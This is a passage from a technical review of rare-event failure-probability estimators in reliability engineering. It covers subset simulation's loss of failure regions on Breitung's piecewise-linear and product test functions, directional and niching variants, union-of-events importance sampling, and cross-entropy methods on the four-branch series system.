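The first part reaches zero at $u_1 = 4$ and the second at $u_2 = 5$. The failure region is therefore that of the footbridge with its crowd limit raised from 4.5 to 5. The system is safe only if both inputs stay below their limits, and since they are independent,

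$$p = 1 - \Phi(4)\,\Phi(5) = 3.196\times10^{-5}$$

The right-hand region, $u_1 \ge 4$, contributes $3.167\times10^{-5}$ and the upper region, $u_2 \ge 5$, only $2.87\times10^{-7}$. An estimator that finds only the right-hand region is 0.9% too low, which hardly matters. One that finds only the upper region is too low by a factor of 111. (The preprint prints $u_1 \le 2$ instead of $u_2 \le 2$ in the definition of $g_2$. Later papers have the correct condition.)

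The function is difficult because its slopes change. Near the origin, $g_2$ falls ten times as fast as $g_1$, so increasing $u_2$ looks like the quickest way to failure. Beyond $u_2 = 2$, however, $g_2$ falls much more slowly, and the failure boundary is still far away at $u_2 = 5$. As $u_1$ increases, $g_1$ falls gently until $u_1 = 3.5$ and then steeply.

### How the larger region gets lost

Because the function is so simple, we can calculate the levels that subset simulation would choose with an unlimited number of samples. Suppose it keeps the best 10% each time. Each level then consists of a strip on the right and a strip at the top:

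| Level | Probability | $u_1$ at least | $u_2$ at least | Share of the level on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-1}$ | 1.65 | 1.62 | 49% |
| 2 | $10^{-2}$ | 3.73 | 2.33 | 0.9% |
| 3 | $10^{-3}$ | 3.81 | 3.11 | 7% |
| 4 | $10^{-4}$ | 3.89 | 3.89 | 50% |
| Failure | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | 4 | 5 | 99% |

The right-hand side contains nearly all of the failure probability. It has half of the samples at the first level but less than 1% at the second. To reach the second level, a sample on the right has to move from about 1.65 to 3.73, and only one in 520 of the samples there is that far out. At the top, 19% of the samples are far enough out to reach the second level.

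With 500 samples per level, the algorithm keeps 50 as starting points for the next set of Markov chains. On average, 0.47 of those 50 are on the right. If the samples were independent, 62% of runs would keep none on the right, and the correlation within chains makes this more likely. Such a run will almost never reach the right side again, because a chain at the top would have to jump across the safe zone into a strip with a tiny probability. All later populations move towards $u_2 = 5$, and the run ends with an estimate near $\Phi(-5)$.

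The calculation agrees well with experiment. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, ran the method 100 times with these settings, and 77 runs never reached the neighbourhood of the design point at $(4, 0)$. The mean of all 100 estimates was $2.4\times10^{-5}$, so the other 23 must have averaged about $10^{-4}$, three times the true value. Almost no run gave an estimate close to the true probability. The 23 runs overestimated it on average because even one surviving starting point out of 50 gives the right-hand side 2% of the next population, while its true share is 0.9%.

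### A correct average over wrong runs

Kanjilal and Bect repeated the experiment 10,000 times for each of several sample sizes, keeping the best 20% of samples at each level. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the number of evaluations of $g$ needed to reduce the error to 10% by averaging independent runs.

| Samples per level | Mean estimate | Coefficient of variation | Log error | Evaluations per run | Evaluations for a 10% error |
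|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | $3.46\times10^{-5}$ | 4.07 | 2.14 | 2,386 | 4.0 million |
| 500 | $3.23\times10^{-5}$ | 2.90 | 1.89 | 4,527 | 3.8 million |
| 1,000 | $3.21\times10^{-5}$ | 1.92 | 1.56 | 8,428 | 3.1 million |
| 4,000 | $3.26\times10^{-5}$ | 0.92 | 0.71 | 29,347 | 2.5 million |

With 500 samples per level, the mean estimate is 1% above the exact value, with a standard error of 2.9%, so the estimator passes the usual test for bias. But most runs end near $\Phi(-5) \approx 2.9\times10^{-7}$, which is too low by a factor of almost a hundred, and the rest are several times too high. The log error would be 1.89 if 85% of runs returned exactly $\Phi(-5)$ and the others returned the exact value. Since the estimates in both groups scatter, the real share of runs that end near $\Phi(-5)$ is probably a little lower.

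The mean therefore does not show what a user would get from a single run, and it becomes useful only after hundreds of runs. With that many runs, there is no point in using subset simulation, because crude Monte Carlo reaches a 10% error on this problem with 3.1 million evaluations.

A few repetitions are still worthwhile, and they help more here than for the pipe with one misplaced proposal. If 77% of runs miss the main region, five runs all miss it 27% of the time. Otherwise, at least one estimate is a hundred times larger than most of the others, so the user knows that something is wrong. Taking the median or discarding the large estimate as an outlier is dangerous, because that estimate comes from the only run that found the main region.

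Breitung made 500 runs on a related function, $g = \beta^2/2 - u_1u_2$, and found the estimates so skewed that error bars calculated from their mean and standard deviation had little meaning. The logarithms of the estimates were roughly Gaussian, so Breitung recommends calculating the interval on the log scale. That would still fail for the piecewise-linear function, because the logarithms of its estimates have two separate peaks.

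### The same failure region, written differently

Subset simulation uses $g$ only to rank its samples, so replacing $g$ by $100g$ or $g^3$ does not change the estimate. When $g$ is the minimum of two functions, rescaling only one of them can change the estimate, because it changes how samples near one boundary rank against samples near the other.

The footbridge form, $g = \min(4 - u_1,\ 5 - u_2)$, has the same failure region as the piecewise-linear function, but it is easy for subset simulation. At the first level about 91% of the probability is on the right, and this share increases at each later level.

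Engineers can create this kind of problem by accident. A beam may fail through too much stress or too much deflection, and the analyst combines the two safety margins by taking the smaller. Expressing the deflection margin in millimetres instead of metres makes its value a thousand times larger, so subset simulation may rank the samples almost entirely by stress until deflection is close to its limit. The choice of unit may therefore change the estimate, even though it doesn't change the failure probability.

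Breitung gives an example in which one component fails above $u_1 = 5$ and the other below $u_2 = -4$. With two linear margins, subset simulation finds the correct probability of about $3.2\times10^{-5}$. Breitung then replaces the second margin by a logistic curve,

$$g_2^* = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(u_2+4)}} - 0.5$$

and reports that the samples now go to $(5, 0)$ and the estimate drops to $2.87\times10^{-7}$. The formula as printed does not do this. The logistic curve never rises above 0.5, whereas $5 - u_1$ stays above 0.5 until $u_1$ passes 4.5, so nearly all samples rank by $u_2$ and move towards the correct region. The preprint has probably lost a scale factor. Multiplying the curve by 100 leaves the failure region unchanged and does send nearly every run the wrong way. Anyone who wants to use this example should include the factor.

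Yang, Cao and colleagues (2018), including Siu-Kui Au, who co-invented subset simulation, studied this dependence systematically in *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*. They confirmed that the method can be sensitive to the form of the component functions and traced the effect to the way it generates samples at each level. Normalising the components removes the effect of scale, which would solve the problem with millimetres, but it does not help when a component is a nonlinear function such as an exponential. For those cases they proposed a generalised subset simulation, which is robust as long as rewriting a component changes neither its failure region nor the direction in which it increases. Breitung's piecewise-linear function meets that condition because $g_1$ and $g_2$ are merely stretched versions of $4-u_1$ and $5-u_2$. The generalised method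 assumes that the system's components can be identified, which may not be possible when a simulator returns a single number.

### How far Breitung's criticism goes

Breitung's essay *Is it time to adjust the sails?* argues that subset simulation is flawed in principle. A correct method must search globally for every failing point at the minimum distance from the origin. Subset simulation finds the nearest points for an easy threshold, then searches only near them as the threshold falls. This works if the nearest point moves continuously, but it can jump. For the piecewise-linear function, it jumps from $(0, 3.89)$ to $(3.89, 0)$ when the threshold passes $1/9$.

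The essay illustrates the jump with a second function, which combines

$$g_1 = 0.6 + 0.025\,(u_1-u_2)^2 - \frac{0.1}{\sqrt2}(u_1+u_2), \qquad g_2 = 5 + \frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt2}$$

by taking the smaller. Along the diagonal, the boundary of $g_1$ is 6 from the origin in one direction and that of $g_2$ is 5 away in the other. (The coordinates that Breitung prints for these points don't fit the formulas, though the argument survives.) The near boundary contributes $\Phi(-5) = 2.87\times10^{-7}$, and numerical integration gives about $3.7\times10^{-10}$ for the far one. But $g_2$ falls below $g_1$ only when a sample is already more than 4 standard deviations out on its side. Only about one initial draw in 300,000 on that side would survive the first level, so practically every run with 500 samples follows $g_1$ and returns an estimate almost 800 times too low. This is a harder test than the piecewise-linear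 function, where a fair number of runs do find the main region.

Breitung's preprint also includes an example where the difficulty lies in the distribution of the inputs rather than in $g$. Failure occurs when $1.5x_1^2 + x_2^2 \ge 52$, where $x_1$ is Gaussian and $x_2$ is Gaussian up to 3.5, with a much heavier Pareto tail beyond that. The samples moved towards large $x_1$ because nothing near the origin indicates the heavy tail. Integrating over the tail gives a failure probability of about $2\times10^{-6}$, nearly all of it from large $x_2$. The two sides where $x_1$ is large contribute about $7\times10^{-9}$.

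Breitung concludes that the estimates are "systematically biased" and that nobody should use the method unless the geometry is obvious. The first claim is too strong. Kinnear and DiazDelaO restate the standard result that the estimator is consistent and asymptotically unbiased if the thresholds are fixed in advance and different chains are uncorrelated. Kanjilal and Bect's 10,000 runs agree with this, since their mean is correct to within its error. Breitung observed the apparent bias that Glasserman and colleagues described for splitting, in which the average is right only because of rare runs, so a single estimate is still likely to be misleading.

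The table of levels suggests that subset simulation is reliable when every region that matters at the final level also supplies a good number of starting points at each earlier level. For the piecewise-linear function, starting points on the right are scarcest at the step to the second level, and getting an average of ten there would take about 10,600 samples per level. That is feasible here, and the falling log errors in Kanjilal and Bect's table show the improvement. Kinnear and DiazDelaO also mention keeping a larger share of the samples or letting the chains take longer steps. But the user of an unknown $g$ cannot tell how large any of these adjustments needs to be. Breitung makes the same objection, while conceding that enough samples would solve all of the preprint's examples.

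The functions' author designed them to cause trouble, but a published model of a car's suspension has a similar shape, with more abrupt changes of slope. Kinnear and DiazDelaO tested this model, whose failure probability is $1.32\times10^{-6}$. Sequential importance sampling, a close relative of subset simulation that tightens its levels smoothly instead of cutting them off, found no failures in any of 100 runs.

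### Giving each direction its own threshold

The directional subset simulation of Kanjilal and Bect divides the input space into bins, each a wedge of directions from the origin. At every level, each bin has its own threshold, set so that a fixed share of its samples passes. A wedge where $g$ falls slowly therefore keeps some of its samples, even if they all rank below those in another wedge. When a bin reaches failure, the algorithm multiplies the bin's initial probability by the conditional probabilities at its levels. The total estimate is the sum over bins. The algorithm stops when the bins that have not yet reached failure could add at most 0.1% to the total.

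Kanjilal and Bect tried three ways of cutting the plane into two equal bins. The results for 500 samples per level were:

| Method | Mean estimate | Coefficient of variation | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subset simulation | $3.23\times10^{-5}$ | 2.90 | 1.89 |
| Diagonal cut | $3.61\times10^{-5}$ | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| Upper and lower halves | $3.74\times10^{-5}$ | 2.13 | 0.51 |
| Left and right halves | $3.51\times10^{-5}$ | 2.96 | 1.88 |

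The diagonal cut separates the two failure regions and works well, although the mean is 13% too high at this sample size. With 4,000 samples per level, the mean is within 2% of the exact value.

Splitting the plane into left and right bins barely changes the log error, because the right bin contains the whole right-hand failure region and half of the upper one. The two regions still compete for samples within that bin, as they did without bins.

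When the space is cut into upper and lower halves, the lower half contains half of the right-hand region and none of the upper one, so nothing there can mislead subset simulation. Even if the simulation fails in the upper half, the run still returns about $1.6\times10^{-5}$, or half of the true probability. The log error is nearly as low as for the diagonal cut, but because this cut limits the underestimate to a factor of two instead of preventing it.

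Someone who knows how a system fails can choose sensible bins, and Kanjilal and Bect think engineers often will. Without that knowledge, the obvious choice is one bin for every combination of input signs, or four bins for two inputs, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. Each bin needs enough samples to estimate its own threshold. Kanjilal and Bect suggest starting with a single bin and splitting it when the samples form clusters, but leave this for future work. The branching subset simulation of Kinnear and DiazDelaO already does something similar. It evaluates $g$ halfway between pairs of samples, groups those with no safer point in between, and restarts the algorithm separately in each group's part of the space.

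### Niching importance sampling

Kinnear and DiazDelaO later used the halfway test in an importance sampling method. "Niching" is a term from evolutionary optimisation for keeping several separate solutions alive at once. The method works as follows:

1. Draw one input from its own distribution and start a short Markov chain there. Take the best of its ten points, start a new chain from it, and forbid any step to a worse value of $g$ than that point's. Repeat until a point fails or progress stops.
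2. Record the end point. From then on, reject any sample $x$ that belongs to the same niche as a recorded point $y$, which is the case if $g\big(\tfrac{x+y}{2}\big) \le \max\big(g(x), g(y)\big)$.
3. Start again from a new draw. If the draw is rejected, try again with more and more random noise added, and end the search after about a hundred rejections in a row.
4. Run Markov chains inside the failure region from each failing point, and fit a mixture proposal to them with one component per chain.
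5. Correct the weights of the components, since a chain in an unimportant region produces as many samples as one in an important region.
6. Draw importance samples 250 at a time, improving the proposal when their weights vary too much, until the estimated coefficient of variation falls to 0.1.

On the piecewise-linear function, suppose that the first search ends at $(0, 5)$. The point halfway to $(4, 0)$ is $(2, 2.5)$, where $g = 0.25$. That midpoint is safer than either end, so the two ends belong to different niches. The point halfway to the origin also has $g = 0.25$, but the origin has $g = 0.85$, so the test assigns the origin to the upper niche. Most new draws fall near the origin, so the algorithm rejects them. The added noise is essential because it moves the starting point far enough from the origin for a second search to begin.

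To test the method with more inputs, Kinnear and DiazDelaO embed the two-dimensional problem in a larger one. If $s$ inputs replace each original one, they define

$$z_1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt s}\sum_{j=1}^{s} x_j, \qquad z_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt s}\sum_{j=s+1}^{2s} x_j$$

and use $g(z_1, z_2)$ as the new performance function. Both sums are independent standard Gaussians, so the failure probability is still $3.196\times10^{-5}$ for any $s$. The linear threshold with $d$ inputs is the same construction applied to a single input. The table gives mean estimates over 100 runs in units of $10^{-5}$, with coefficients of variation in brackets.

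| Inputs | Sequential importance sampling | Improved cross-entropy | Niching importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.16 (2.80) | 2.92 (0.35) | 3.05 (0.07) |
| 100 | 2.95 (2.31) | 0.027 (0.24) | 3.06 (0.10) |
| 300 | 2.83 (2.73) | 0.030 (1.09) | 3.07 (0.11) |

Of the two older methods, sequential importance sampling behaves like subset simulation: its estimates have a reasonable mean but vary hugely between runs. With 100 inputs, the improved cross-entropy method, a version with smoother intermediate steps, gave estimates that agreed to within about 24% but were over a hundred times too low. None of its runs had found the right-hand region. Repeating the runs would reveal the large spread of sequential importance sampling, but not the error in the cross-entropy estimates.

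Niching importance sampling avoids both failures, but all three of its means are about 4% below the exact value, while their standard errors are around 1% or less. Missing the upper region entirely would lower the estimate by only 0.9%. The stopping rule may be part of the cause, because it ends a run as soon as the estimated error is small and so favours runs that have not yet drawn a large weight. For most engineering purposes a 4% error is negligible.

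The number of evaluations rises from 1,440 with two inputs to 9,420 with 100 and 24,400 with 300, because the method's number of Markov chain steps is proportional to the number of inputs. Sequential importance sampling stays at around 12,500 evaluations. The embedding is a fairly mild high-dimensional problem, since only two directions matter however many inputs there are. A method that first searches for the important directions, like that of Uribe and colleagues, could undo the embedding. Kinnear and DiazDelaO present it as a controlled test and add a portfolio model with up to 252 inputs that is inherently high-dimensional.

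They also describe the method's limits. By default, the search stops once it has collected slightly more than ten failing points. If a system has more important regions than the search allows, the method will almost certainly underestimate its failure probability, though a number of effective niches close to the limit can serve as a warning. The search wastes some evaluations when there is only one region, and crude Monte Carlo may need fewer evaluations when there are very many.

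Two other methods use $g$ differently. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) presents a method that checks only whether each point fails, so the slope of $g$ cannot mislead it. The method expands the explored area evenly from the origin and covers the space with triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, whose number grows quickly with the number of inputs.

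*Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) instead fits polynomials to $g$ in separate parts of the input space. Most of its 50 runs at first underestimated the failure probability, as Breitung intended when he designed the function. But when the estimate stops changing, the algorithm turns to whichever part of the space has the most probability, which led it back to the right-hand region. One run reached $3.16\times10^{-5}$ after 480 evaluations, with a 95% interval from $3.16\times10^{-5}$ to $3.16\times10^{-5}$. The exact value is 1% higher, outside the interval. The estimate is close to $\Phi(-4)$, so this run probably missed the upper region, and the interval reflects only how well the fitted polynomials agree. A reference value of $3.2\times10^{-5}$ from $10^8$ crude Monte Carlo draws has an error of almost 2%, too large to reveal the 1% difference.

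### Four equal regions

The second test function is $g = 12 - |u_1u_2|$. It has one failure region in each quadrant, and the nearest failing points are $(\pm\sqrt{12}, \pm\sqrt{12})$, at a distance of 4.90 from the origin. To find the failure probability, we need the distribution of the product $w = u_1u_2$. For a given $u_1 = u$, the second input has to be $w/u$, so the density of the product is

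$$f(w) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{1}{|u|}\,e^{-\frac12\left(u^2+w^2/u^2\right)}\,du = \frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^\infty e^{-|w|\cosh t}\,dt = \frac{K_0(|w|)}{\pi}$$

where the substitution $u = \pm\sqrt{|w|}\,e^{t/2}$ gives the second integral, and $K_0$ is its standard name, the modified Bessel function of the second kind of order zero. Failure means that $w$ is at least 12 or at most $-12$, so

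$$p = \frac{2}{\pi}\int_{12}^\infty K_0(w)\,dw = \frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^\infty\frac{e^{-12\cosh t}}{\cosh t}\,dt = 1.350\times10^{-6}$$

The last integrand is smooth and falls off quickly, so summing half a dozen values at steps of 0.25 already gives four correct digits. Kanjilal and Bect's reference value from $10^8$ crude draws, $1.33\times10^{-6}$, is 1.5% lower, which is well within its sampling error of almost 9%.

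For the one-sided version, $g = \beta^2/2 - u_1u_2$, Breitung gives the exact failure probability as $K_0(\beta^2/2)/\pi$. That expression is the density of $u_1u_2$ at the threshold $\beta^2/2$, not the probability of exceeding it. The mistake is easy to miss because $K_0$ falls almost exponentially, which makes the density and the remaining area nearly equal far out in the tail. Breitung's formula is 3.8% too high at a threshold of 12 and 7% too high at 6. At a threshold of 0.04, where failure is common, it gives 1.06, while the true probability is 0.44. The approximation that Breitung derives from it, $\sqrt2\,\Phi(-\beta)$, is still correct for large $\beta$, because a missing factor of 2 in an intermediate formula is only a misprint. Doubled for the two-sided function, the approximation gives $1.36\times10^{-6}$ at a threshold of 12, less than 1% above the exact value.

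Subset simulation often misses some of the four regions. In 50 runs on the same function with a threshold of 15, Breitung counted nine that found all four regions, 29 that found three, 11 that found two and one that found one. This is a mode coverage of 73%. Kanjilal and Bect's 10,000 runs at a threshold of 12 show that the missing regions don't make the estimates too low, although Breitung expected them to. The table gives mean estimates in units of $10^{-6}$.

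| Samples per level | Ordinary: mean | Above exact value | Log error | Four bins: mean | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.52 | 13% | 0.40 | 2.12 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 1.44 | 7% | 0.29 | 1.69 | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 1.41 | 4% | 0.22 | 1.56 | 0.24 |
| 4,000 | 1.38 | 2% | 0.16 | 1.46 | 0.17 |

The means are slightly too high, but the excess shrinks as samples are added. With 4,000 samples the excess is 2%, and it is real because the standard error of the mean is only 0.5%. The brute-force reference value is too imprecise to establish an excess this small.

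The missing regions do no harm because of symmetry. Subset simulation doesn't add up the probabilities of the regions it finds. It multiplies the shares of samples that pass each level, and those shares are the same in every quadrant. If $Q$ is any one quadrant and $F_t$ is a level of the simulation, then

$$P(F \mid F_t \cap Q) = P(F \mid F_t)$$

The early levels, where all four quadrants still have samples, give the correct probability of reaching $F_t$. After that, by symmetry, samples in one quadrant estimate the remaining factor as well as samples in all four would, apart from random error. The piecewise-linear function lacks this symmetry. Its second-level samples are far more likely to lead to failure if they are on the right, so losing the right-hand samples ruins the estimate.

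A correct estimate of the total failure probability therefore doesn't show that a run found every failure region. In the typical run that Kanjilal and Bect show, directional subset simulation with one bin per quadrant found all four regions. Its log errors are slightly worse than those of the ordinary method because it estimates four thresholds from the same number of samples. Kanjilal and Bect consider this loss of accuracy acceptable when engineers need to know each region's contribution. An ordinary run that ends in a single quadrant would attribute the whole failure probability to one of the four failure modes.

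Such a run can also bias a later calculation. If an engineer fits a narrow importance sampling proposal to its failing samples to get a more precise answer, the new estimate will settle near $3.4\times10^{-7}$, a quarter of the true value, because importance sampling counts only the failure regions its draws reach. The second calculation would replace a roughly correct estimate with a wrong one that has a smaller error bar.

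## Many overlapping failure regions: series systems and unions of events

The footbridge falls if either the wind or the crowd overloads it. Engineers call this a series system, meaning one that fails as soon as any component fails. Lanzafame, in *System Reliability*, gives the example of a ring of dikes. Each segment can slide or erode, and either failure at any segment counts as a failure of the ring. Such a system can have hundreds of failure regions, which overlap because the same high water strains every segment.

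Let $H_j$ be the event that component $j$ fails and $P_j$ its probability, for $j = 1, \dots, J$. The system's failure region is the union of the $H_j$. The $P_j$ alone don't determine the probability of this union. Haukaas (2024), in *System Reliability*, calls the exact calculation hard at best.

### Adding up the components

Adding the $P_j$ counts an input twice if it makes two components fail. For example, problem RP33 in rprepo's *Reliability problems*, a public collection of test functions, has three standard Gaussian inputs and two components. One component fails when $x_3 \ge 3$ and the other when $x_1+x_2+x_3 \ge 3\sqrt3$. Both failure boundaries are planes at distance 3 from the origin, so each component fails with probability $\Phi(-3) = 1.350\times10^{-3}$, and the two probabilities sum to $2.700\times10^{-3}$.

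The overlap depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two quantities that cross their thresholds, here $1/\sqrt3$. For two thresholds at the same distance $\beta$,

$$P(H_1\cap H_2) = \Phi(-\beta)^2+\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{\arcsin\rho} e^{-\beta^2/(1+\sin\theta)}\,d\theta$$

This gives a joint failure probability of $1.24\times10^{-4}$, so the system's failure probability is $2.576\times10^{-3}$ and the sum of the component probabilities is 4.8% too high. If the components were independent, they would fail together with probability $1.8\times10^{-6}$. Their shared input makes joint failure 68 times as likely.

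Now add a third component that fails when $x_1 \ge 3$. The three probabilities sum to $4.050\times10^{-3}$, and subtracting the three pairwise overlaps leaves $3.799\times10^{-3}$. Inputs that make all three components fail have now been added three times and subtracted three times, so their probability, $1.6\times10^{-6}$, has to go back in. The result is $3.801\times10^{-3}$. The general rule is inclusion-exclusion:

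$$p = \sum_i P(H_i)-\sum_{i<j}P(H_i\cap H_j)+\sum_{i<j<k}P(H_i\cap H_j\cap H_k)-\dots$$

It has $2^J-1$ terms, or more than a million for 20 components. Stopping after the single terms always gives an upper bound, and stopping after the pairs gives a lower one. A cruder pair of bounds needs only the components' own probabilities:

$$\max_j P_j \;\le\; p \;\le\; \bar p = \sum_j P_j$$

The upper limit $\bar p$ is called the union bound. It is accurate when components rarely fail together and can be far too high when they often do.

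### Sampling the union directly

Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2017), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, study an estimator that corrects the union bound for overlaps. The idea goes back at least to 1983, when Karp and Luby used it to count the members of overlapping sets. It works as follows:

1. Choose a component at random, with probability $P_j/\bar p$.
2. Draw an input $x$ from its own distribution, restricted to the inputs that make that component fail.
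3. Count the components that fail at $x$. Call the number $S(x)$, which is at least 1.
4. Record $\bar p/S(x)$, repeat $n$ times and take the mean.

An input that makes three components fail can come up in three ways, and dividing by three corrects for this. Formally, the proposal density is

$$q(x) = \sum_{j}\frac{P_j}{\bar p}\cdot\frac{\mathbf 1_{H_j}(x)f(x)}{P_j} = \frac{S(x)f(x)}{\bar p}$$

The importance weight $f/q$ is therefore $\bar p/S(x)$. Its average under $q$ is the integral of $f$ over the failure region, which is $p$, so the estimator is unbiased. For the variance, the second moment of one draw is

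$$E_q\!\left[\left(\frac{\bar p}{S}\right)^2\right] = \int_F\frac{\bar p}{S(x)}f(x)\,dx \le \bar p\,p$$

and the variance of the mean is at most $p(\bar p-p)/n$. A second bound holds however the events overlap. The average of $S$ over failing inputs is $\bar p/p$, so the second moment divided by $p^2$ equals $E[S]\,E[1/S]$, where both averages are over failing inputs. Since $S$ lies between 1 and $J$, the product $(S-1)(S-J)$ is never positive, which rearranges to $S+J/S\le J+1$. The averages obey the same inequality, and two positive numbers whose sum is at most $J+1$ have a product of at most $(J+1)^2/4$. Hence

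$$\delta^2 \le \frac1n\left(\frac{(J+1)^2}{4J}-1\right)=\frac{(J-1)^2}{4Jn}$$

where $\delta$ is the coefficient of variation. The rarity of failure doesn't appear in it. On the two-component example, the relative variance is 0.023 per draw, so a hundred draws give an error of 1.5%. Crude Monte Carlo would need 1.7 million.

The estimate always lies between $\bar p/J$ and $\bar p$, so it cannot be zero, but its error bar can be wrong. If no draw makes two components fail, every recorded value equals $\bar p$ and the estimated variance is zero. Owen and colleagues saw this in a model of the European power grid, where none of their 10,000 draws contained a double failure. This limits the share of double failures to about three in ten thousand, so the estimate was good even though its error bar was wrong.

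### Tests with bounded answers

In one test, the failure probability is known almost exactly. The safe region is a polygon with 360 sides, all touching a circle of radius 6, and the two inputs are standard Gaussian. The probability of falling outside the circle is $e^{-18} = 1.52\times10^{-8}$, and the thin gap between the circle and the polygon changes this by less than 0.05%. The union bound is 23 times too high because the half-planes beyond neighbouring sides overlap almost completely. With 1,000 draws, the estimator's typical error was 2.3%. The standard R package for Gaussian probabilities, mvtnorm, had an error of 66%, and most of its estimates were well below the true value. At radius 2, where failure is common, mvtnorm's error was about 0.03%, compared with 2% for the estimator.

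A third method picks random directions from the origin and integrates along each line. On the polygon, a hundred directions gave about fifteen correct digits, because the boundary is nearly equally far away in every direction. Owen and colleagues then generated 200 problems with 20 to 500 inputs and randomly oriented half-spaces. Random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the components rarely fail together and $p$ must be close to the union bound. The directional estimates were usually below even the lower bound $\max_j P_j$, once by a factor of more than $10^{30}$. The union estimator stayed very close to the union bound throughout.

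The largest tests concern power grids, where failure means that the phase difference between two connected points exceeds a limit. A model of the Polish grid has 326 random inputs and 5,772 such limits. In the rarest of the four settings, the estimated failure probability was $3.7\times10^{-23}$, with a standard error of 0.24% from 10,000 draws. No exact value is available for comparison, but the bounds show that the probability is between $3.6\times10^{-23}$ and $4.2\times10^{-23}$.

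The method requires a list of the components, the probability of each, and a way to sample from each. All three are easy to get for linear thresholds with Gaussian inputs, but a simulator that returns a single number provides none of them. This matters less for testing other estimators, because a tester can place a thousand half-spaces in 300 dimensions, get a precise reference value from the union estimator, and then run the tool under test without the list.

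### The four-branch system

The best-known series system in this literature has only two inputs. OpenTURNS's *Using the Waarts four-branch serial system*, a page from an open-source software project, traces it to Waarts's thesis at Delft in 2000. The inputs are standard Gaussian and

$$g = \min\begin{cases}3+0.1(u_1-u_2)^2-\frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt2}\\[2pt] 3+0.1(u_1-u_2)^2+\frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt2}\\[2pt] u_1-u_2+\frac{7}{\sqrt2}\\[2pt] u_2-u_1+\frac{7}{\sqrt2}\end{cases}$$

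The first two branches have curved boundaries that come within 3 of the origin, and the other two have straight boundaries at distance 3.5. There are two design points but four failure regions, so a method that searches only for the nearest failing points will miss half the regions.

Most people score their methods on this problem against a simulated value. The Munich sheet's is $2.26\times10^{-3}$. Yet the problem doesn't need simulation. Turning the axes by 45 degrees, with $v=(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$, makes the straight branches fail at $|v|\ge3.5$ and leaves a one-dimensional integral for the curved ones:

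$$p = 2\Phi(-3.5)+2\int_{-3.5}^{3.5}\varphi(v)\,\Phi\!\left(-3-\tfrac{v^2}{5}\right)dv = 2.223\times10^{-3}$$

The Munich value is 1.7% too high, which is within its sampling error. The integral also shows that the straight branches account for 21% of the failure probability. The regions overlap only far from the origin, where the overlaps contribute less than $10^{-11}$, so adding the component failure probabilities is accurate for this series system.

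The constants vary from paper to paper, and they affect both the failure probability and which boundaries contribute most to it. Replacing $7/\sqrt2$ by $6/\sqrt2$ moves the straight boundaries in to a distance of 3 from the origin and doubles the failure probability to $4.46\times10^{-3}$. Gao and Karniadakis make failure rarer by adding a constant $z$ to $g$. Each unit of $z$ moves the curved boundaries out by 1 but the straight ones by only 0.71, so the straight ones are nearer once $z$ reaches about 1.7. By $z=4$, the regions beyond the straight boundaries contain practically all of the failure probability.

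### Safe cross-entropy sampling

Gao and Karniadakis tested a change to the improved cross-entropy method, which fits a mixture proposal with a fixed number of components. Their safe version starts with 20 components and gradually removes the redundant ones. In the early rounds it also draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, which places some samples much further out, and it phases out these draws as the proposal settles. The table combines the exact probabilities from the integral with the errors that Gao and Karniadakis reported, each for the mean of 50 runs.

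| $z$ | Failure probability | Share from straight branches | Safe version | Older version, 2 components | Older version, 4 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.22\times10^{-3}$ | 21% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| 1 | $6.42\times10^{-5}$ | 40% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | $1.22\times10^{-6}$ | 73% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 34% |
| 3 | $2.00\times10^{-8}$ | 95% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 53% |
| 4 | $2.49\times10^{-10}$ | 99.5% | 1.5% | 3.7% | 58% |

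Giving the older version one component per failure region made it much worse for rare failures. Gao and Karniadakis suggest that the weights become unbalanced. They chose two components as the alternative because two regions dominate at $z=0$. Two regions also dominate at $z=4$, but they are not the same two.

The reference values come from $10^{13}$ crude Monte Carlo draws. At $z=4$ these contain only about 2,500 failures, which gives the reference a sampling error of about 2%, so the safe version's reported error of 1.5% could come entirely from the reference. Computing the integral takes a fraction of a second and would have shown whether it does.

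A second problem is harder, with

$$g=\min\left\{z-1-u_2+e^{-u_1^2/10}+\left(\tfrac{u_1}{5}\right)^4,\ \ \tfrac{z^2}{2}-u_1u_2\right\}$$

The first component fails at the top of the plane, and the second, a one-sided version of the product function, fails at the upper right and lower left. All three regions come within a distance $z$ of the origin. The two upper regions merge, but the lower-left one is separate. As $z$ rises from 3 to 4.5, the performance function changes more abruptly near one of the regions, and samplers tend to miss that region.

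| $z$ | Safe: error of mean | Safe: coefficient of variation | Older, 3 components: error of mean | Older, 3 components: coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.3% | 4.6% | 2.4% | 61% |
| 3.5 | 1.0% | 5.8% | 15% | 32% |
| 4.0 | 3.8% | 10% | 23% | 18% |
| 4.5 | 8.4% | 15% | 24% | 7.4% |

From $z=3$ to $z=4.5$, the older version's runs agree more closely with each other, but their mean becomes less accurate. At $z=3$, some runs find the isolated lower-left region and others don't, so the estimates vary widely around a nearly correct mean. At $z=4.5$, numerical integration puts about 24% of the failure probability in that region. This matches the older version's error, so almost every run probably missed the region. Using six components instead of three didn't reduce the error, which was 31%.

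The safe version is clearly better, but its error also grows with $z$. The reference value for this problem comes from $10^8$ draws, about 1,000 of which fail at $z=4.5$, so it has an error of 3%. That error is probably too small to explain the safe version's 8.4%, so some of the safe runs may also be missing part of the failure region.

### Subset adaptive importance sampling

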